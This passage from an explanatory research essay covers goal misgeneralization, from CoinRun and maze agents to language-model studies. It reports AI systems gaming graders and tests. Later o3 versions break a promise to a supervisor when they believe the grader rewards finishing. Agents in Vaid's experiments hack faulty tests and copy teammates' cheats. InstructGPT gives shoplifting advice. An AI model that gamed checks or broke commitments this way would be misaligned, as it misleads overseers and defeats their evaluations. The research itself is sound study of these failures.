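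With standard training, the agents pursued the proxy until the share reached about 10% in the corner and key games and about 1% in the dish game. In the corner game, all the regret methods produced agents that went to the cheese when the share was 1%. These methods store 4,096 levels on which the agent seems to have high regret and train on those levels more often. The more advanced method also creates new levels by making small changes to stored ones, such as adding a wall. When the researchers gave it the exact best score for each level, it prevented goal misgeneralization in all three games at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000.

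The exact best score is usually unknown in practice, so the researchers also used an estimate, the highest reward the agent had ever earned on the level. With this estimate, the advanced method did worse than standard training in the key game. The distinguishing levels there have few chests, so the agent seldom earned a high reward by chance. The estimate therefore made the agent's regret look small, and the adversary passed over the levels the agent most needed.

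Some of the trained mice also failed to get the cheese in particular places in the maze. A store can't repeat levels that never occur, so when training included no distinguishing levels, the methods worked only if the edits could create some, for example by moving the cheese.

The adversary has to choose levels by regret rather than by low reward alone. When the researchers had it minimize reward in the corner game, walls typically made the cheese unreachable in about 80% of its stored levels. Agents can't learn anything from those levels, and they didn't become competent on any type of level. Regret avoids this problem because it is zero when even the best policy earns nothing.

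Several results from the dish game suggest that how much variety an agent needs depends on how prominent the proxy is and how long training lasts, so the 1% and 10% thresholds are not fixed. The researchers had encoded the dish's position six times in the mouse's input and the cheese's only once, to make the dish easier to learn. When they encoded both once, even standard training was fairly robust at very small shares. Longer training also helped: at a share of 0.1%, standard training gradually stopped producing dish-seekers after 200 million steps, though at smaller shares it remained less robust than most of the regret methods even after 1.5 billion steps. Differences in prominence and training length may also explain part of the gap between CoinRun and the maze.

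Agents trained with each method still earned high rewards on ordinary levels in the two cheese games, whatever the share. This is some evidence that an agent can learn the better goal without losing competence. The exception was in the key game, where agents that trained only on levels with many keys and few chests did worse on levels with few keys and many chests. These agents had learned the intended objective from a reward that was correct throughout, but their skill at collecting keys and chests suited the levels they had practised.

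### An agent that guessed two goals

Armstrong and colleagues came closer to correcting a trained agent. Their *ACE* agent (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) first learned CoinRun with the coin at the end. It then explored 50 levels with moved coins, mostly going right and receiving no reward, and saved the images from the first 50 time steps. The algorithm searched for reward functions that fitted the original training but gave different values for the new images. It produced two, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

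A person could then look at an example of what each function rewarded and pick the coin. After that single choice, the agent trained for 100,000 steps on the new levels, using its own estimate of the coin reward. It collected 71.70% of the moved coins, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. A "prudent" version, which maximized the average of the two functions without any human choice, collected 65.42%.

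If the agent continued training the same network, as the description suggests, it changed its behaviour in 100,000 steps, compared with 200 million in the original training. An untrained network would hardly have learned to jump over a chasm in that time, so the agent must have reused much of its skill, which supports some degree of separability. The evidence that it swapped one goal for another is weaker, because adding a habit of going to nearby coins might have produced the same gain, and the agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. Armstrong and colleagues report no death rates, so the effect on its skill is unknown. The algorithm is also proprietary, and its designers gave it reward functions separate from the policy, so its success is weak evidence about whether ordinary training creates such a division.

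Ordinary training changed a misgeneralized goal in Shah and colleagues' tree-cutting agent. The agent lives on a grid with up to ten trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. At first, it learned to cut as fast as it could and destroyed the trees in most copies of its world. After a long period of almost no reward, it learned to leave the trees alone when only one to three remained, and later when up to six remained. With seven or more, it still cut eagerly. So the agent kept its skill at cutting trees and learned when not to use it, which could be a new goal or an old habit with a new condition. The time this took is a poor measure of how hard the change was, because an agent in a world without trees has almost nothing to learn from.

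### The missing comparison with an untrained network

A direct test would be to take an agent that runs past the coin, resume its training on levels where the coin has been moved, and compare it with a network trained from scratch on the same levels. Shah and colleagues' definition of capability relies on this kind of comparison, but none of the experiments above made it. The CoinRun and maze series trained separate agents on different mixtures of levels, and the ACE agent had no untrained counterpart.

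Faster learning alone would not support the separable reading, because a collection of habits would also give the agent a head start. The experimenters should also count deaths while the agent learns its new target. If the agent only has to replace a stored goal, its deaths from familiar hazards should stay about the same. If its running, jumping and preference for the right-hand end are parts of the same habits, learning to stop for coins might disrupt its running and jumping for a while and cause more deaths.

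Slow learning could also be misleading, because the critic would start with wrong predictions. Suppose the coin is 100 steps before the wall. The critic still predicts a reward at the wall, so its estimate at the coin is already about 9.05. When the agent touches the coin by accident, the reward of 10 exceeds the estimate by only 0.95, and the algorithm strengthens that action only slightly. If the agent misses the coin, the prediction error occurs at the wall, when the predicted reward doesn't arrive. The training settings reduce the influence of a prediction error on earlier actions by about 5% per step, so only about 0.5% of it reaches an action 100 steps earlier.

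The agent might therefore learn slowly at first even if its actor could switch targets easily. An untrained network wouldn't have this problem, since it hasn't learned to predict a reward at the wall. The experimenters could deal with this by resuming training with two versions of the agent, one with the old critic and one with a reset critic.

### Does the 2% result answer the counting argument?

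Some people argue that AI systems will probably learn the wrong goals because many goals fit any set of training data and very few of those are what the developers intended. In an online exchange about this *counting argument*, one participant offered CoinRun as a counterexample. A vast number of strange rules would fit the levels with randomly placed coins but would not make an agent seek the coin elsewhere. Yet placing the coin randomly in a couple of percent of the training levels fixed the problem, presumably because the strange rules are more complicated than "get the coin". The participant compared this to estimating the bias of a coin that has landed heads 600 times in 1,000 flips. Almost all possible estimates are wrong, but an observer can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6.

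The other participant replied that nobody should count all goals equally. The argument is that goals that fit the training but generalize badly vastly outweigh those that generalize as people want, even after each goal is weighted by how readily a network would learn it.

A small calculation illustrates the disagreement. Suppose "go to the right-hand end" has a weight of 10, "get the coin" has a weight of 1, and a million strange rules have a combined weight of 0.001. When the coin is always at the right-hand end, all these rules fit the training data, and "get the coin" has a probability of about 9%. Placing the coin randomly rules out "go to the right-hand end" and raises that probability to 99.9%. If the strange rules had a combined weight of 100 instead, the probability after this change would be only about 1%. There are a million strange rules in both cases, so their number alone doesn't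 determine the probability.

CoinRun is evidence that the strange rules have little combined weight in a simple game where the intended objective is a bright object on the screen, which is a fair objection to arguing from their count alone. But the first participant overstated the result, since about a third of the failures remained at 2%, and the maze games needed more variety. The result also can't show how much weight a network would give to an objective as complicated as what people want from an advanced AI system, which was the second participant's concern.

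The first participant also asked why the counting argument wouldn't rule out everything that deep learning already does well, such as classifying images. The same question arises in CoinRun. Many more policies avoid saws only in the training levels than avoid them everywhere, but agents trained on 100,000 levels get through almost all new levels. Anyone who argues from counting that wrong goals are likely has to explain why incompetence isn't just as likely. One possible answer is that designers can easily vary the position of a saw, but often don't know which features of the training to vary to separate what they want from its proxies.

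## Skills and aims in language models

A CoinRun agent only plays CoinRun, so its skill has little chance to serve a second aim. A large language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across a very wide range of writing, and its developers then adjust it with much less further training. The same model can write a program or translate a letter, depending on what a user asks for. Language models are therefore a better place to look for general skills that can serve many aims. But it is often harder to tell why a language model pursues the wrong thing, and goal misgeneralization is only one possible cause.

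In the game experiments, the reward matched what the designers wanted. With language models it may not, so it helps to use Shah and colleagues' distinction between the *ideal objective*, what the designers want, and the *design objective*, what the training scores. If the design objective is wrong and the system learns to score well on it, the problem is *specification gaming*, not goal misgeneralization, because the system has learned what it was trained to do.

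### "What's 6?"

The earliest example involves no reward. In 2022, Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten sample dialogues. In each one, a user asked for the value of an expression with exactly two unknown variables, and the computer asked for the missing values before giving the answer. The team then tried expressions with zero to three unknowns. Gopher handled those with one and three. But when the user asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it produced the question "What's 6?" and gave the answer, 8, only after the user replied "6".

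The intended rule is to ask one question per unknown. Gopher's behaviour is closer to asking one question per unknown but always at least one. Both rules lead to two questions when there are two unknowns, so the ten dialogues fit both. The dialogues also fit the rule "always ask two questions", but Gopher's success with one and three unknowns rules that out.

This is goal misgeneralization under Shah and colleagues' definition, with the dialogues treated as training data. The dialogues contained no mistakes, and the prompt also included an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known. Gopher could clearly do the sum, since expressions with one unknown required the same kind of arithmetic once the user supplied the value.

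The aim looks more like a habit than a stored goal. The computer's first reply in every sample dialogue was a question, and a habit of opening with a question would fully explain "What's 6?" The arithmetic is much less tied to the dialogues, since the network could have applied it to another task under a different prompt, without any change to its settings. That is more flexibility than any of the game agents showed, but it isn't retargeting in the sense of changing something inside the agent, because a prompt is an input. Even the toy Agent B, with its two fixed rules, acts differently when its input changes.

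### Advice for a shoplifter

The second example from 2022 concerns InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless. *Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on a comparatively small amount of data, in this case people's preferences between answers. Someone asked both models how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. GPT-3 continued with similar questions, such as how to get away with murder. InstructGPT gave fluent, detailed advice, such as switching bar codes and bribing an employee.

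Shah and colleagues speculate that the fine-tuning contained few harmful questions. If so, a model would have earned much the same reward whether its goal was "give an informative answer" or "give an informative answer unless it would do harm", just as an agent did whether it headed for the coin or the wall. However, they call this only a possible case of goal misgeneralization, because OpenAI had told the people who compared answers during training to put helpfulness first. Those people may have preferred the shoplifting advice to a refusal. In that case, the model learned what the training rewarded, and the design objective was at fault.

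One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the rewards for harmful answers were noisy because some raters preferred those answers and others didn't. The cause remains unresolved, and the quality of InstructGPT's writing can't help settle it, because the model would write equally well whether or not this guess is right.

Fine-tuning made GPT-3 answer questions instead of listing more of them, using language and knowledge it had mostly acquired beforehand. This suggests that training can redirect a language model's skills without rebuilding them, though one pair of answers isn't enough to tell how much of the skill stayed the same.

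### Narrow lessons that spread

A model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, may also behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. Jan Betley and colleagues described this surprisingly broad effect, known as *emergent misalignment*, in 2025. It isn't goal misgeneralization in the strict sense, because the experimenters supplied bad examples on purpose.

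When fine-tuning on code changes a model's conduct broadly, this suggests that its conduct in many situations depends on something shared. If its habits were unconnected, the training should mostly change how it writes code. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found some evidence of a shared basis in the models' activations. Narrow fine-tuning changed the activations in moderately to highly similar ways for training prompts and unrelated test prompts. They also varied the learning schedule to see whether a model could learn the narrow task equally well with less damage to its broader conduct, and found no strong examples.

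But some test questions bring out much worse behavior than others. Zhang and colleagues could partly predict which ones from the model's activations on the questions alone, recorded before the narrow fine-tuning. So how the model already represented a question affected how much the bad behavior spread to it. A shared disposition whose strength depends on the situation fits these results better than a single stored goal or a set of independent habits.

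To support the structural claim, an experimenter would also have to show that the model's skills survived the fine-tuning. A score for misaligned answers doesn't measure that. Ordinary programming tests are ambiguous too, because a model trained to write insecure code may fail them even if it can still write secure code. Asking it to find security flaws in other people's programs would be a better test. If it found as many flaws as before but kept writing them into its own programs, the fine-tuning would have changed its behavior without removing its knowledge.

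Good conduct can also carry over to new situations. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios targeting beneficial traits improved a model's conduct on dozens of benchmarks. The gains extended beyond the areas used in training and persisted under adversarial pressure. This counts against the claim that skills carry over to new situations while intended goals don't. In these models, both good and bad conduct carried over further than the training examples required.

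### Teaching o3 what its grader likes

When the CoinRun agent ran past the coin, observers couldn't separate its goal from what it had learned about the coin's location. With language models, experimenters can separate the two by training a model on documents that change what it takes to be true. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) used this method on versions of OpenAI's o3 model.

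Højmark and colleagues, who open with the CoinRun example, study how models relate to the *grader*, the automated process that scores a model's outputs during reinforcement learning. A model that tries to satisfy its grader behaves the same as one that tries to do what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents the grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. Here "believes" is shorthand for information the model has absorbed and acts on.

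They created the beliefs by fine-tuning models on invented articles, memos and training manuals, about 4,600 documents for each preference. Some documents, for example, described a grader that gave higher scores to programs with double quotation marks. A model might follow such a preference only because it infers that users share it, so the team always set the grader against another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership. They trained two copies of each model with the preferences reversed and calculated

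gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f),

where G is the grader, D is the other party, and R is the share of programs in which the model used feature f. A model that always followed the grader would have a gap of 1, one that always followed the other party would have a gap of −1, and one that ignored both would have a gap of 0. (For averages over several tasks, they used a version based on log-odds.) The documents described only what each party preferred and never how AI models behave, so the models couldn't simply copy an example.

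The team first checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, that it had trained to please three different parties. The measurement mostly identified the right party, except that the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader in three of the four sets of tasks.

They then tested four stages of a single capabilities-focused o3 training run with no safety training. They made 36 fine-tuned copies of the model at each stage and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, later versions favored the grader more strongly. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and the law, so the later versions had not just become more responsive to any preference in the documents.

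In the most striking test, which concerned honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and a leadership that wanted honesty. In the other set, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise after learning that the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise after learning that the grader rewards honesty |
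|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The odds of a broken promise were about twice as high under one belief as under the other in the early version, and nearly 70 times as high in the late version. The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so the change in its behavior came from learning that the grader rewards honesty.

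Whether this is goal misgeneralization depends on what the run's graders rewarded. If they always rewarded what OpenAI wanted, a model that learned to pursue their approval learned a proxy goal even though the reward was correct, as the CoinRun agent did. But a capabilities-focused run may not have rewarded keeping promises, and coding graders often have flaws that a model can exploit. In that case, the broken promises could come from the design objective. The measurement shows what the model responds to but does not identify the cause.

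o3's response to the made-up preferences favours something like the separable reading, at least for the aim of doing what the grader rewards. Those preferences didn't exist during o3's reinforcement learning, so the model can't have practised a response to them. It had to combine a new belief about the grader with a tendency to do what the grader rewards, and the same tendency showed up in choices as different as quotation marks and broken promises. The toy Agent A similarly walks to a new place when someone alters its map.

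The gaps don't show whether the fine-tuning damaged the model's skill, because the team discarded garbled outputs and attempts that contained no valid solution. The rise over the run was clear in some sets of tasks and mixed in others. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of tasks. They say a model may reason about graders in programming tasks and rely on other rules of thumb in ordinary conversation. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training. The effect did not appear, so reinforcement learning doesn't always produce it.

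Højmark and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to cheat on programming tests. On a choice between two ways of building a list, this training raised the average gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. As in emergent misalignment, the models were deliberately trained to behave badly. The effect again spread beyond the trained behaviour, since neither way of building a list is a form of cheating.

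### The same model, alone and in a team

Højmark and colleagues changed their models' settings to alter what the models believed. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, changed only what an agent could see. His 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, each a copy of a language model that could read files and submit work.

The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so that correct code would fail it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. A cheating agent wrote code to pass the faulty test, which its instructions forbade. Some agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' code, with each submission marked as accepted or rejected. These are some of the results, taken from several experiments:

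| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7% |
| A working cheat, with no indication of who wrote it | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| A cheat in the record, which an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 59 of 172 (34%) |
| No earlier work, but a sentence explaining that code which passes the visible tests is accepted | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| A teammate's cheat in the record, marked as accepted | 94% |

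Vaid considers two explanations. The mark of acceptance may act as permission, or the teammate's code may supply a method that the agent would not have found itself. If the second explanation is right, seeing a cheat increases the agent's ability, so the agents in the table would not all be equally capable of cheating. However, 44% of the agents that saw only the sentence about acceptance worked out a cheat with no example to copy. At least that share could already cheat, although only 7% did when working alone.

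Agents also copied the same cheat less often when the record marked it as rejected or left it unmarked than when it was marked as accepted. Adding one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Since agents still copied the cheat often after its acceptance was reversed, permission can't be the whole explanation, and seeing an example of code that passes the test seems to have its own effect.

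Exploiting the faulty test in Vaid's experiments is *reward hacking*, which means earning a passing score through a flaw in the grading. The results don't strictly demonstrate goal misgeneralization. The models' original training might have rewarded similar cheating, in which case the design objective was at fault. Or it might have rewarded only honest work, in which case the models failed to carry the intended aim into teams. The experiments don't show which happened.

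These results show one set of skills serving two incompatible aims. The network's settings and the rule against cheating stayed the same, while a label or an extra sentence determined which aim the agent used its programming skill for. This supports the separable reading's claim about general skills more than its claim that training fixes a distinct, stable goal. Whatever counts as the agent's aim here depends on its surroundings, much as the maze agent's choice between the cheese and the corner did.

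The aim also faded once the agent's surroundings changed. Vaid gave some agents a second problem in the same conversation, with no earlier work to look at. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

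A defender of the separable reading could reply that the agents' aim never changed. Perhaps they always want to submit work that the system will accept, and the record only changes their belief about what it will accept. Critics raised the same objection to the edits of the maze agent's cheese channel. This explains why the labels matter, but it does not easily explain why some agents copied a rejected cheat. Vaid also looked inside a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, for a signal that normally appears when the model has been told that cheating is allowed. On a scale from 0 for an agent working alone to 1 for an agent with explicit permission, the signal was 0.49 with an accepted cheat and 0.35 with an unlabelled one. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this adds little evidence. Højmark and colleagues' method would be a stronger test. An experimenter could teach two copies of a model opposite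 beliefs about what such systems accept and then show both the same unlabelled cheat.

The models also differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. It evidently understood the problem, so lack of skill is unlikely to explain why it didn't cheat. Training can apparently produce an aim that this kind of pressure doesn't shift. However, Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and mentions another experiment in which an earlier one, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

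### Why varied training might favour broad aims

Satisfying a grader is useful in almost any task that has one, while running to the right is useful in CoinRun and few other tasks. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to explore when training should favour aims that are useful across many tasks. In each attempt at a task, the simulated system either reasons about what will earn reward or uses a skill specific to that task. Training makes the higher-scoring approach more common, and each approach improves with use.

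With only one task, reasoning about reward can outcompete a task-specific skill if it scores better from the beginning or improves fast enough to catch up. With many tasks, it also matters how well each approach transfers between them. Suppose a system makes 10,000 attempts. A specific skill can get up to 10,000 attempts' worth of practice if they are all at one task, but at most 100 if they are spread evenly over 100 tasks and specific skills don't transfer. An approach that transfers perfectly can learn from all 10,000 in either case. For the same amount of training, more variety therefore favours the approach that works on every task. In the simulations, enough variety could make reward-seeking dominant even when it was very rare at the start.

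Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) examines the wider question of why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It introduces a formal framework for measuring the training pressures responsible, and the researchers tested this framework on real models. *Physics of RL* supports its prediction about variety only with a simplified model, so the prediction is still a hypothesis.

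The argument depends on what transfers between tasks. One commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic, which isn't an aim, probably also transfers to many tasks. Varied training might therefore produce broad skills and leave the aims narrow. Another commenter thought that drives specific to one context could make the best strategies there easier to notice and learn. The simplified model also assumes that ordinary improvement at a task never helps a system that reasons about reward, which *Physics of RL* describes as probably unrealistic. A programmer who wants to please an examiner still benefits from being good at programming. *Physics of RL* predicts that removing this assumption would make reward-seeking easier to reach, so the conclusion might still hold.

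If the prediction is right, the remedy that worked in CoinRun may fail for this aim. Moving the coin in some training levels worked because it broke the link between the wall and the reward. No training task can break the link between reward and "whatever the grader rewards", since they are the same thing. Even the regret methods described earlier, which search for the levels where an agent does worst, would not correct this aim, because a skilled reward-seeker does well on every level that has a grader. More varied training would eliminate cruder proxies but not this one. Højmark and colleagues similarly warn that broader training may not remove reward-seeking.

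CoinRun is therefore a poor guide to language models in two respects. First, the lack of evidence for a separate goal in its agent's network is weak evidence about whether o3 has one. The agent had one task and saw only the game, so an aim that holds across tasks would not have helped it in training, and it received no information about a grader. Second, the agent's failure to pursue the intended goal when the coin was moved does not show that goals generally transfer poorly to new situations, since fine-tuning can change a language model's behavior far outside the area of the training examples.

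Researchers could test part of this with game agents. They could train some agents on one game and others on a hundred, with the same total practice, and display on the screen which object currently gives a reward. They would then display an object that had never given one. If the prediction holds, the agents trained on many games should be more likely to go for the new object, while those trained on one game should keep heading for objects that had given rewards before. Counting how often each group died on the way would show whether their skill had also carried over.
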